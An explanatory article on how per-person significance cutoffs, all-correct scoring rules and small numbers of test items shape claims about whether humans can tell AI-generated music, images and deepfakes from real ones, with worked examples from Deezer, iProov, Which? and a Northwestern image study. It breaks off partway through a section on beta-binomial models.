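# How significance thresholds and small item counts shape human baseline claims in AI evaluation

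## What a human baseline is, and the arithmetic of small tests

A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on a test also used to evaluate an AI system. Claims that a model has overtaken humans, or that people can no longer tell its output from the real thing, rely on a human baseline. The baseline depends on people's ability, but also on how many questions researchers ask each person, what score they count as success, how many statistical tests they run, and whether they report results for individuals or the group. On short tests, these choices can affect the baseline more than ability does.

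In an invented example, 100 people are equally good at telling AI-generated images from photographs, and each is right about a random image 75% of the time. A researcher shows each person a fresh random set of ten images and asks whether each image is AI or real. She decides that a person "can tell" if their score beats guessing at p below 0.05, the usual threshold. That takes nine right answers out of ten, which on average about 24 of the 100 people achieve. The resulting headline is that three quarters of people cannot tell AI images from real ones.

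Nobody in the room fits that description. All 100 people are equally good, and only luck determined which 24 reached the cutoff.

An item is one question, image, track, puzzle or task in a test. The chance level is the score that guessing would produce, here 50% because each item has two possible answers. Nine out of ten is the per-person cutoff, the score a participant must reach to count as able.

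A baseline also needs the right people and conditions. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) ask for a large sample of people who do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. They propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations in AI companies' model reports, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how much time they had, how the evaluators recruited them, and a measure of statistical uncertainty. The invented researcher could do nearly all of this and still get her main claim wrong.

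### Where the cutoff comes from

Someone who guesses on ten two-choice items has a one-half chance of getting each item right, so all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of right and wrong answers are equally likely. One pattern has all ten right. Ten patterns have nine right, since the single miss can fall on any of the ten items. Forty-five have eight right, one for each pair of items that could be missed.

So a guesser scores nine or better in 11 patterns out of 1,024, which is 1.07% of the time, and eight or better in 56 out of 1,024, or 5.47%. The cutoff is the lowest score that guessers reach less than 5% of the time. Eight just misses and nine qualifies. For any number of items *n* and any chance level *q*, the probability of scoring at least *c* by guessing is

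$$P(X \ge c) = \sum_{k=c}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

and the cutoff is the smallest *c* that brings this below 0.05.

That probability is the p-value of the score. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines a p-value as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. Here the assumptions are that the person is purely guessing and that the answers are independent. Because the calculation assumes guessing, a p-value of 0.055 for eight out of ten does not mean that the person has a 5.5% probability of being a guesser.

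The test is one-sided, so only high scores count as evidence against guessing. Greenland and colleagues consider this appropriate when the question has a direction, such as whether a score is better than chance. A two-sided test, which also counts low scores, would double the p-values. Five right out of five would then have a p-value of 0.0625 and no longer be significant, and the cutoff on 50 items would rise by one correct answer.

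The table gives the one-sided cutoffs for two-choice tests, and the share of people at three levels of true accuracy who would reach them.

| Items | Cutoff (p < 0.05) | Guessers who pass | 60%-accurate people who pass | 75%-accurate people who pass | 90%-accurate people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none (3 of 3 has p = 0.125) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 8% | 24% | 59% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 5% | 24% | 74% |
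| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 13% | 62% | 99% |
| 50 | 32 | 3.2% | 34% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The last three columns show the power of the per-person test, which is the probability that it detects an ability of a given size when the ability exists. With three items the power is zero for everyone, even someone who never misjudges an image, because a guesser has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right, which is too high for a perfect score to be significant.

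Going from five items to ten barely raises the pass rate of the 75%-accurate people and lowers that of the 60%-accurate people. This happens because scores come in whole numbers, so no cutoff on ten items passes exactly 5% of guessers. The researcher has to choose between a cutoff that passes 5.5% and one that passes 1.1%, and the 5% limit requires the stricter one. Had she accepted eight out of ten, about 53% of the 75%-accurate people would have passed instead of about a quarter. Raising the limit on lucky guessers by half a percentage point would therefore have changed her conclusion from "three quarters can't tell" to "most people can."

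An all-correct rule, which requires a right answer on every item, is the strictest cutoff a test allows. The claim that 97% of people cannot recognise AI music comes from a test scored with this kind of rule.

### What a failed test leaves open

The step from "did not beat chance" to "cannot tell" is the weakest in the invented headline. Greenland and colleagues include several forms of this mistake in their list of misinterpretations. A nonsignificant result does not make the tested hypothesis true, and in a small study noise can hide even a large effect.

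A confidence interval, which is a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, makes the gap visible. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) explains that if researchers repeated a study many times in the same way, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. For someone who scored eight out of ten, the exact 95% interval for true accuracy runs from 44% to 97%. "Cannot tell" is a strange summary of that range, because it includes near-perfect accuracy as well as guessing.

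How researchers present a nonsignificant result affects how often readers wrongly take it to mean "no effect". Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistics. In work with Australian university students who had some statistical teaching, 39% made this mistake when they saw the result as a significance test, against 13% when they saw it as a confidence interval. The review left out studies of laypeople, so it gives no direct figure for newspaper readers.

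A group can score well above chance even when none of its members reaches the significance cutoff individually. Suppose ten people each score eight out of ten. None reaches the cutoff, so a strict count gives "0% can tell". But together they have 80 right answers out of 100, and a group of guessers would do as well less than once in a billion tries. Greenland and colleagues make the same point about studies. Five studies with p = 0.10 each are all nonsignificant, yet their combined p-value is 0.01.

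The same reasoning applies to the invented room. If everyone in it were guessing, the researcher should expect about one pass among the 100 people, but she got 24. The probability of 24 or more passes by luck is less than one in a billion billion, so her data are overwhelming evidence that at least some people in the room can tell. But she reported the share who passed as if it were the share who have the ability.

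Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, give a formula for what such a count can support. If α is the share of guessers who pass and γ is the share of the population who would pass on merit, then the expected share of passes is

$$\theta = (1-\gamma)\,\alpha + \gamma$$

If ten people out of 100 pass a ten-item test and α is 1.07%, γ is about 9%. Ince and colleagues interpret this as the proportion who would pass this particular test, and note that some people may have an ability too small for it to detect. How many people the test misses depends on its power. If everyone with the ability is 75% accurate, only 24% of them pass. The same ten passes that might suggest 90% of people lack the ability would then also fit a population in which about 38% have it.

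In their simulations, the estimated share depended mostly on the number of trials per participant. Adding participants made the estimate more precise but did not shift it. A researcher who keeps ten items and recruits ten thousand people will therefore still find that 24% pass, with a smaller margin of error.

### Counting lucky guessers

The discussion so far has been about people who can do a task but fail the test. The opposite error, where people who can't do the task pass, matters when someone wants to show that people, or some of them, can do it.

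If all 100 people in the room are guessing, about one passes a ten-item test on average, and the chance of at least one pass is 66%. On a five-item test, about three pass, and the chance of at least one pass is 96%. A researcher who then interviews the "gifted spotters" will be interviewing lucky guessers. This is the problem of multiple comparisons, in which some of many significance tests succeed by luck. It applies equally to subgroups. Twenty independent comparisons by age, job and country, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. McKinney and colleagues ask evaluators to account for multiple testing whenever they reuse data, including when they ask several questions about a single input or patient.

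The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 100 people, the threshold for each becomes 0.05/100 = 0.0005, which keeps the probability of at least one false pass to 5% or less.

The correction greatly reduces the test's power. On ten items, a perfect score has a p-value of 0.00098, which is above 0.0005, so nobody can pass. On 20 items, the cutoff rises from 15 to 18, and the share of 75%-accurate people who reach it falls from 62% to 9%. On 50 items, the cutoff rises from 32 to 37, and the share falls from 97% to 64%.

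The Swedish statistician Sture Holm published a less strict version in 1979. His method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99, the next with 0.05/98, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. It gives the same guarantee against false passes as Bonferroni's method and never passes fewer people. In the 50-item room, suppose 64 people score 37 or better, as expected. The threshold for the 65th person is then 0.05/36, or 0.0014, and a score of 36 is enough to meet it, so about eleven more people pass. On ten items Holm's method does not help, because its first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's and even a perfect score fails to meet it.

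Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns AI evaluators against overly conservative corrections, noting that Bonferroni's method overcorrects when comparisons share items, because their results depend strongly on one another. The need for a correction also depends on the claim. Naming the individuals who can tell the difference, or claiming that at least one exists, requires guarding against even one lucky pass. To estimate only the share of people who can, evaluators can leave the cutoff alone and subtract the expected number of lucky guessers, as the formula from Ince and colleagues does. Correcting each person's test and then reporting the share who fail is about the worst combination, since the correction increases that share.

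Some evaluators now calculate no statistics on very short tests. Arawjo's software for analysing AI evaluations sets the minimum at 15 items, partly because simulations showed that false alarms were hardest to control below that size without losing statistical power. Omitting statistics altogether is a more common problem. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 published benchmark papers, only 16% of which report any.

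### People and items are both samples

A study can avoid per-person cutoffs by reporting the mean score over all participants, but the answers behind that mean are not independent. If 100 people each judge ten images and 75% of their 1,000 answers are right, that is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent answers would be, because people differ in skill and images differ in difficulty. If everyone saw the same ten images, a different ten might have given a different figure.

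Researchers in educational testing worked out the bookkeeping for this long ago, under the name of generalizability theory. It splits a score into an overall mean, an effect of the person, an effect of the item, and a residual, which holds whatever is left: this person's particular trouble with this item, plus plain noise. For *N* people who all answer the same *K* items, Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives the variance of the overall mean as

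$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{person}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{NK}$$

Each source of variation shrinks only as its own sample size grows. Adding people reduces the first and third terms but not the middle one, which does not contain *N*.

Suppose the true average is 75%, people's skill varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and item difficulty varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. With that spread in difficulty, nearly half the public gets many of the images wrong, while almost everyone gets others right. Right-or-wrong answers with a mean of 0.75 have a total variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. People account for 0.01 of it and items for 0.04, leaving a residual of 0.1375. The standard error, which is the square root of the formula, is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one.

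| People | Items | Answers collected | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 13.8 points |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 11.8 points |
| 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 11.5 points |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 5.3 points |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.3 points |

With three items, the standard error can't fall below about 11.5 points (20 divided by the square root of three), however many people take part. Ten people who each judge 30 images estimate the average more precisely than ten thousand people who each judge three, with a hundredth of the answers. With a standard error of 11.5 points, the 95% interval around a score of 75% runs from roughly 52% to 98%, or from barely above guessing to almost perfect. Even that is optimistic, because it treats the spread of item difficulty as known, and three images are too few to estimate that spread well.

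A survey company with ten thousand respondents would normally report a much smaller error. Without the item term in the formula, the standard error drops to about a quarter of a point. That figure is correct for the average score on those three images, but wrong for a claim about AI images in general. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) describes how, in psychology experiments, the false positive rate grows as participants are added, up to 100%, if the analysis does not treat the items as a sample. The table shows why. Two sets of three images will almost always differ somewhat in difficulty by chance, and with enough people, any such difference will be statistically significant in an analysis that ignores items.

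The number of items also limits statistical power, however many people take part. Suppose people's true average is 65% and the study has three items. The average is then only 1.3 standard errors above chance, and a one-sided test has a roughly 36% probability of detecting the difference, whether the study has a thousand participants or a million. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* criticizes conventional methods of power analysis because they do not treat the items as a source of random variation and therefore give the wrong advice on how to design such a study.

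There is a reasonable case for ignoring the item term when a claim concerns only the items tested, because they are then not a sample of anything. Brennan allows for this, noting that treating a condition of measurement as fixed makes the inference easier but narrows what the score can stand for. In his example, a writing test with three essay prompts and two raters, the reliability coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88 when the prompts count as fixed, but the result then covers only writing on those three prompts. Similarly, a benchmark with few images can support a precise statement that people scored 75% on it, but the broader claim that people can spot AI images 75% of the time needs many images.

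Testing an AI system and people on the same items also helps, but only partly. If a batch of images happens to be easy for both, that shared effect cancels when their scores are subtracted. Brennan distinguishes absolute error from relative error, which applies when only the ranking of people matters. In the writing test, the standard error is 0.35 for the first and 0.30 for the second. Difficulty that affects only one side does not cancel, and only more items can average it out. For example, a person may recognize a fake image by a sixth finger that a classifier misses, and the reverse also happens.

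The principle extends beyond people and images. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the same theory to benchmarks in which one language model grades the answers of others. In these benchmarks, the term for a particular judge's tendency to favour a particular system shrinks only with more judges, not with more items.

### Four claims that sound alike

Even with plenty of people and items, "humans can do this" has at least four meanings. In another invented example, 100 people try ten puzzles with open answers, so guessing is hopeless. Twenty people solve nine puzzles each, and not all of them miss the same one. The other eighty solve three each, and an AI system solves six.

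| Claim | What it measures | Result for the people | The AI system, at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average person can | group average | 42% | is ahead |
| Most people can | share of people who reach a stated score | 20% solve at least half | outscores 80 of the 100 |
| Some person can | best individual score | 90% | is behind |
| The group together can | pooled score: every puzzle that one or more people solved | 100% | is far behind |

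All four rows are accurate, so a company could cite the first to claim superhuman performance, and a sceptic could cite the last to claim that humans lead by 40 points.

Nobody in this group scores anywhere near 42%, so the "average person" of the first row does not exist here. Ince and colleagues simulated a sharper case with two groups. Everybody in the first had a moderate effect, while in the second three quarters had practically none and a quarter had a very large one. The averages did not differ significantly, yet the estimated share of people showing the effect was 61 percentage points higher in the first group. An average therefore cannot support a claim about "most people". Such a claim requires counting individuals, which again requires a per-person cutoff and many items. Burnell and colleagues avoid a pass mark, and so avoid declaring anyone unable, by placing the AI system on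 the distribution of human scores and reporting the percentage of people it outperforms. Short tests still make that percentage less accurate, because luck spreads people's scores out.

The claim that "some person can" do a task is the easiest to satisfy and the most exposed to luck. If 100 people guess on ten two-choice items, the best of them will score nine or ten about two times in three. On a long test, luck matters little, and the top score depends mostly on who took the test. *MANBench* (2025), a test of reasoning over images and text, reports a best human score next to the average one. The top scorer was a 21-year-old student with a background in mathematics, computer science and algorithm competitions and the highest grades in the class. The student averaged 90.48% across nine categories and more than a thousand items, which lucky guessing can't explain. The benchmark's documentation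 notes that this is the best performance within the experiment, not the best anyone could do. A different sample would have had a different top scorer, and a larger sample would probably have had a higher top score. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring an AI system to match the top human score, and remarked that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

A pooled score rises with the number of people even if nobody improves. If each person solves any given puzzle with probability *s*, independently of the others, the probability that none of *N* people solves it is (1 − *s*)^*N*. Ten people who each solve 30% of the puzzles have a pooled score of about 97%. Real groups' scores rise more slowly because people tend to get stuck on the same hard puzzles. Pooling is a sensible way to check that someone can solve each puzzle, and the claim that humans solve 100% of the tasks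 in ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests, makes most sense as the result of such a check. But a pooled score is a poor guide to how one person would do, and an AI system that takes the test alone is in the same position as one person.

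## The 97% and 99.9% headlines from quizzes that required every answer right

The all-correct rule is the opposite of pooling, because a person who makes a single mistake gets no credit. Quizzes with this rule produced two widely repeated claims: that 97% of people can't recognise AI music, and that 99.9% can't recognise deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images and videos, often of people.

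### Three rock tracks

The music figure comes from Deezer (2025). The French streaming company hired the polling firm Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries, including the United States, Brazil, France and Japan. The survey ran online from 6 to 10 October 2025, with quotas to match each country's population. Participants first heard three tracks and judged whether each was fully AI-generated. Two were, and 97% of participants "failed". According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three tracks were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

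Deezer's release does not define failing, but O'Brien's *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* (The Verge, November 2025) reports that participants had to be right about all three tracks to pass. A listener who spotted both AI tracks but also thought Juicy Lucy was AI counted as unable to tell the difference, just like a listener who got everything wrong.

If every answer were a coin toss, about one participant in eight would get all three right, or 1,125 of the 9,000. Only about 270 did. Random guessing would rarely produce a count more than about 60 away from 1,125, so participants must have been doing something else.

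The answer options might explain the low pass rate, but Deezer did not list them. Its release describes the task as determining "whether or not" the tracks were AI, which suggests a separate answer for each track. In O'Brien's account, people were asked which tracks, "if any", were completely AI-generated, which suggests a list with boxes to tick. The right answer on such a list has two ticks, so people who assume there is only one fake and tick one box would fail, as would people who skip the audio and tick nothing. Neither account mentions a "don't know" option, which would also have lowered the pass rate.

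Each of the four imaginary crowds in this table would pass at roughly the rate Deezer found.

| What the listeners do | Get all three right | Single answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Guess, but call each track AI only 19% of the time | 3% | 40% |
| Guess, but call each track AI 97% of the time | 3% | 66% |
| Judge two tracks correctly 80% of the time and the third 5% of the time | 3% | 55% |
| Pick at random among "AI", "human" and "don't know" | 4% | 33% |

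The first two crowds can't hear any difference, but they lean towards one answer. Guessers who call each track AI with probability *p* pass with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), since they must call both AI tracks AI and the other track human. That probability peaks at about 15% and falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. The third crowd is good at two of the tracks but fooled by the other, perhaps because that track has a feature that most people wrongly take as a sign of a human band.

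A 3% pass rate is compatible with anywhere from 3% to 68% of all answers being correct. The share would be 3% if everyone who failed got no tracks right, and 68% if they all got two of the three right.

O'Brien obtained the tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people with the same prompt. One person got all three right, and 43% of the individual answers were correct, or 13 out of 30. O'Brien considers this much less dire than the headline, but it is slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between two choices. Several listeners told him that one song was so obviously AI that it had to be a trap, so they answered "real". He does not name the song, but if it was one of the AI tracks, these listeners heard the difference and still gave the wrong answer.

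A re-run with ten people can't settle much. Thirty coin tosses produce 13 heads or fewer about 29% of the time. The 95% interval for the share of listeners who would get all three right runs from 0.3% to 45%, so the re-run is consistent with both Deezer's 3% and the 12.5% expected from coin tossing.

Deezer surveyed enough people to estimate the pass rate on these three tracks to within half a percentage point. But only two of the tracks were AI-generated, at a time when Deezer was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. Two songs are too few to support a claim about AI music in general, and adding listeners would not fix that.

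The choice of songs affects results. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) used songs that ordinary users had made with the music generator Suno, so the researchers did not pick the AI songs themselves. Listeners heard one AI song and one human song and had to identify which was which, so they could not simply call everything human. Scientific American reports that they chose correctly 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. The researchers also controlled how similar the two songs were, and found that listeners identified the AI song more reliably when the pair was similar. In another test, quoted in Chorus.fm's *AI Generated Music Is Hard for Humans to Detect*, the average score was 46%, and listeners were wrong more often than right for a few genres, especially instrumental ones. Deezer's headline might have been different if its three tracks had come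 from another genre.

### Two people in two thousand

The deepfake figure comes from iProov's *Most Consumers Can’t Identify AI-Generated Fakes* (2025). iProov, a British company that sells biometric identity checks, showed real and deepfake images and videos to 2,000 consumers in the UK and the US. Only 0.1% of them judged every item correctly, which was two people according to Dataconomy's *2000 people took a deepfake test only 2 got it right* (2025).

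Readers can't interpret an all-correct rate without knowing the number of items, which iProov's release omits. The best clue is a public quiz that iProov launched alongside the results (The Next Web, 2025). The quiz had ten items, according to *It's almost impossible to spot deepfakes now, as this quiz proves*, whose writer took the quiz. The study may have used a different set, and iProov's *Are You a Deepfake Detective?* now directs visitors to an updated version.

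If the study did have ten two-choice items, a guesser would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, so about two of 2,000 guessers would get perfect scores, which matches iProov's result. Much better participants taking a longer test could also produce that result. The table gives the accuracy at which 0.1% of people would get everything right, if they were all equally skilled, all items were equally hard and the answers were independent.

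| Items in the test | Accuracy per item that gives a 0.1% pass rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 71% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 50 | 87% |

The headline "0.1% can detect deepfakes" could describe people who are guessing or people who are right seven times in ten, depending on the number of items, which iProov left out. Because real people and items vary, other results could also produce it. Even on a ten-item test, 1,998 people could have scored nine and two people ten, which would give the same headline with an average score of about 90%.

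The writer who took the public quiz scored nine out of ten in 44 seconds and found it "pretty easy". That score passes the significance cutoff for a ten-item test, but iProov's rule requires every answer to be right, so the writer would still be counted among the 99.9% who can't tell real from fake.

iProov evidently had more detailed results, since it reports that participants were 36% less likely to identify a synthetic video than a synthetic image. It also makes a reasonable point about realism: participants knew to look for deepfakes, and people who aren't on the lookout would probably miss more. Knowing that fakes are present can also make people suspicious of real images, however, and the all-correct rule penalises that as well.

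Another identity-verification company, Veriff, reported the average score on its quiz instead of the share of people who got every answer right. The average was 55% on 12 photos and videos, according to Biometric Update's *Veriff dares you to take the Deepfake Quiz*. If everyone had a 55% chance on each item, about 0.08% would get all 12 right, so Veriff could have announced that fewer than one person in a thousand can spot a deepfake. The average is far more informative than that dramatic claim because it shows that people did only slightly better than a coin toss.

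### What the missing scores look like

The British consumer organisation Which? (2026) ran a similar test and published enough detail to show what a failure rate leaves out. Its researchers took two deepfake videos and two genuine ones from social media, showed each of 514 UK adults a random three of the four, and asked which were real and which were fake. The polling company Deltapoll ran the survey online from 6 to 9 March 2026 and weighted the results to represent the UK adult population.

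The headline result was that 70% failed to identify all their videos correctly. But Which? also reported that 8% got none right and 21% got one right. That leaves 41% with two right and 30% with all three. Adding up the correct answers gives

$$\frac{0 \times 8 + 1 \times 21 + 2 \times 41 + 3 \times 30}{3 \times 100} = 64\%$$

The largest group of people who "failed" therefore made only one mistake. Comparing the scores with those of three hypothetical populations gives a better idea of the viewers' ability. Percentages are rounded.

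| Videos right | Which? participants | Everyone guesses | Everyone is 64% accurate | A fifth are always right, the rest guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 12.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 21% | 37.5% | 25% | 30% |
| 2 | 41% | 37.5% | 44% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 12.5% | 27% | 30% |

The participants clearly weren't guessing, since more than twice as many got everything right as guessers would. The last column has the same pass rate as the real data, so we can't tell from the 70% headline whether there were a few experts or most people had some ability. We can tell from the other scores, because a mix of experts and guessers would have fewer people with two right than Which? found. The results are closer to the column where everyone is 64% accurate, but with a few more people at both extremes, so viewers probably differed somewhat in skill.

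Unlike Deezer's test, where calling all three tracks real would score 33% because two were AI and one was human, Which? drew its videos at random from equal numbers of real and fake ones. A guesser who favors "real" or "fake" would therefore still average 50% in the long run, so the 64% is good evidence that people could tell these particular videos apart.

The result still comes from only four videos. Which? considered a fake advert for the pharmacy chain Boots the more convincing of the two fakes, and its own researchers spotted it mainly because of the account that posted it, which was not Boots's verified page, rather than anything in the footage. A different pair of fakes could easily have moved the average by ten points or more.

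The article's statement that people "cannot reliably spot AI fakery" is fair, since someone who is wrong about one video in three is not reliable. The press release makes a stronger claim, describing hundreds of people as "unable to identify faked content". Some of them may have identified every fake they saw and missed a perfect score because they judged a genuine video to be fake.

### When one mistake is enough

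There is a serious case for the all-correct rule. Both fakes that Which? used had led to phishing websites, set up to steal personal and payment details. A person who spots two scams and falls for the third can still lose their savings, so an average of 64% may be too forgiving as a measure of safety. The argument also applies to iProov's business, because turning away other impostors does little to help a bank that has let one into an account.

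But this argument is about missed fakes, and the rule also counts genuine items called fake as errors. Someone who calls every video fake would never fall for a phishing advert, yet would always fail the Which? test, because any three of its four videos include at least one real one. The share of people who believed at least one fake would fit the argument, with the share who rejected at least one genuine item reported beside it. Deezer, iProov and Which? could have calculated both from their participants' answers.

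The pass rate also falls as the test gets longer, even when people's ability stays the same. People who are right 95% of the time, independently on each item, have an 86% chance of a perfect score on three items, 60% on ten and less than 1% on a hundred. Similarly, almost everyone who sees enough deepfakes will eventually believe one, but to estimate that risk, researchers need to use the number of fakes people encounter in daily life rather than the number of items in a quiz.

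*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), which announces Deezer's second annual survey, reports a statistic with the same property. Nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Because one track is enough to count, the percentage depends on how many tracks people have in their playlists as well as on how common AI music is.

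The harm argument hardly applies to the music test, because a listener who mistakes one AI song for a human one loses very little. Deezer describes harms from fraudulent streams and a threat to musicians' income, and neither depends on whether a listener can get all three answers right. The case for labelling AI music, which 80% of respondents supported, doesn't depend on that either, since labels would be useful even to people who get two out of three right.

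No pass mark works well with only three tracks. Deezer could defend requiring three correct answers on the grounds that half of all people guessing at random would meet a two-out-of-three pass mark. Reporting the percentage of correct answers for each track would have avoided the need for a pass mark.

The all-correct rule should also apply to the detection software that might replace human judgment. Which? sent eight fake videos to a deepfake detection team at Kingston University, whose tools conclusively identified only three as fake, so they failed under that rule too. A second expert used other algorithms to examine three of the videos that the Kingston team had identified as real, and judged all three fake. The public took different tests, so these results can't show whether people or software did better, but they suggest that "humans can't tell" is a poor reason to trust a detector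 without seeing its score.

### From a quiz score to a headline

Deezer and iProov both had a commercial interest in their results. Deezer's 2025 release promotes its tool for detecting AI music, which the company put on the market in January 2026 (Deezer, 2026). Reuters' *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026) covered an early deal. iProov concluded that people "need to rely on technology" to detect deepfakes, and recommended the kind of facial biometrics it sells. Which? advertised its technical support subscriptions on the page with its results, and it campaigns for stricter rules on scam adverts.

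These interests give each organisation a reason to lead with the most alarming of several accurate numbers, but they do not make the scores false. Deezer hired an outside polling company, and Which? published far more of its results than the other two.

The claim became broader in headlines and news coverage. The body of Deezer's release reports that 97% "failed" a task with three tracks, but its headline says 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music. Reuters' *Are you listening to bots?* called the figure "staggering" and AI music "virtually undetectable", without mentioning the number of tracks or the rule that every answer had to be right. The Independent's *Humans can no longer distinguish AI music from real music, study finds* extended the claim from 97% of people to humans in general. Its "no longer" also implies a decline, which one survey can't show.

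By 2026, BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* had restated the figure as "only 3% of listeners" being able to tell the difference. This adds the claim that the 3% who passed have that ability, which Deezer's data don't support. Guessing by coin toss would have produced four times as many passes, and the formula from Ince and colleagues, which subtracts lucky guessers, would put the share of able listeners below zero. That impossible result is a sign that the coin-toss model doesn't fit, and that nobody can work out from the pass rate how many people can recognise AI music.

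iProov did most of the rewording itself. The headline of its announcement on the press release service Business Wire was that "Only 0.1% of People Can Accurately Detect AI-Generated Deepfakes", although participants also had to recognise the real items. The Next Web turned this into 99.9% who "couldn't distinguish between the real and the deepfake". Biometric Update's *Only 0.1% of people can tell a deepfake, says iProov* at least named the company behind the claim in its headline.

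Even a fact-check missed the problem. Black Dot Research's *Did a survey find that 97 percent of people can’t tell* (2025) traced an Instagram post to Deezer's survey, noted that the company had a vested interest, and rated the claim accurate. It mentioned the two AI songs and the real one, but relied on the sample size of 9,000, which it said "suggests a genuine shift in the audio landscape".

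## Counting the people who beat chance at spotting AI images

A less strict way to count the people who can tell real images from fake ones is to allow a mistake and check whether each person did better than guessing. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) did this in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* for 15,205 people who each judged ten images. They found that 34% got at least nine right, compared with the roughly 1% expected from guessing. This is solid evidence that many people can spot AI images, but 34% is not the share of people who can.

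### The website and its 599 images

The researchers, most of them at Northwestern University, set up a public website where visitors judged whether pictures of people were real or AI-generated. In the main phase, from February to June 2024, 37,568 visitors gave 539,749 answers about 599 images. The images included 149 photographs whose origins the team had verified and 450 images made with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion.

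The team made more than 3,000 AI images and kept those that did not look artificial at first glance. To measure the effect of this selection, it generated 482 new images from the prompts for 39 of the chosen ones and showed all the new images to visitors. The hand-picked images were harder to recognise as AI-generated than 84% of the new ones, so a test with unselected images would have produced higher scores.

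Kamali and colleagues left out people who failed to recognise an obviously fake image, and answers from people who said they had seen the image before. Because they were interested in ambiguous cases, they also removed every image that people judged correctly more than 90% of the time. These 68 AI images and four photographs accounted for 14% of all answers, and including them would raise average accuracy by two or three percentage points.

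After the exclusions, participants were right about 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real ones. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025), the university's own account of the study, answers "For the most part, yes!" and reports that people could tell real from fake in "about five out of every six images". That is higher than the 75% of answers that were right. The figure probably comes from a different result in the paper, that with enough viewing time only 17% of the AI images fooled people as often as guessing would. The experiment gives 75% when the unit of analysis is an answer, 83% when it is an AI image, and 34% when it is a person. Kellogg Insight also confuses people with images when it reports that some participants recognised only 32% of AI images. In the paper, 32% is the average score on the most deceptive AI image among the people who saw it.

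### Could the passers have been lucky?

Visitors could stop whenever they liked, and three quarters saw 16 images or fewer. To compare people fairly, Kamali and colleagues scored everyone who judged at least ten images on their first ten. If all 15,205 people had been guessing, about 163 (1.07%) would have reached the cutoff of nine correct, whereas about 5,170 actually did.

The 1.07% figure holds only if a guesser has an even chance on every image, which was not quite true at first. Until May 2024 the website did not balance real and AI images. If it drew evenly from the 599 images, three quarters of what people saw was AI-generated, and someone who answered "AI" every time had a 24% chance of passing. At the start, participants called 63% of images fake. Guessers who did so at the same rate would pass about 3% of the time on such a mix, or about 440 of the 15,205. That is still far too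 few to explain the result, and overall accuracy stayed at 75% when the researchers dropped the early data.

*Human vs. AI* (2024) has the same problem. It gave 200 participants 60 images each, 20 real and 40 AI-generated. A participant who couldn't tell the two apart but answered "AI" every time would get 40 right, above the cutoff of 37 for a 60-item test with even odds.

The paper counted the people who beat chance to show that the images were not perfectly photorealistic, and it also reported how many would be expected to do so by luck. It did not correct for multiple comparisons, and did not need to for this purpose. Subtracting lucky guessers with the formula from Ince and colleagues only lowers the share of people who beat chance from 34% to 33%.

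If everyone were equally skilled, with 75% accuracy, 24% would score nine or ten, which is less than the 34% who did. Differences in skill would account for the excess. If half the participants were 90% accurate and the other half 60%, the average would still be 75%, but 39% would score nine or ten, because the better half would gain more of these scores than the weaker half would lose.

Selection may also explain the pass rate. The 15,205 were the two in five participants who continued for at least ten images, and people who are doing well may be more likely to continue. If they were all 78.8% accurate, 34% would pass even with no difference in skill. The pass rate is consistent with either explanation, but the full set of scores could distinguish them, and the researchers have published every response.

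### What happens with five, 20 or 50 images

A beta-binomial model describes people who differ in skill. Each person has a true accuracy, the share of images they would classify correctly in the long run. These accuracies follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 100%. Each person's score varies around their own accuracy by luck.

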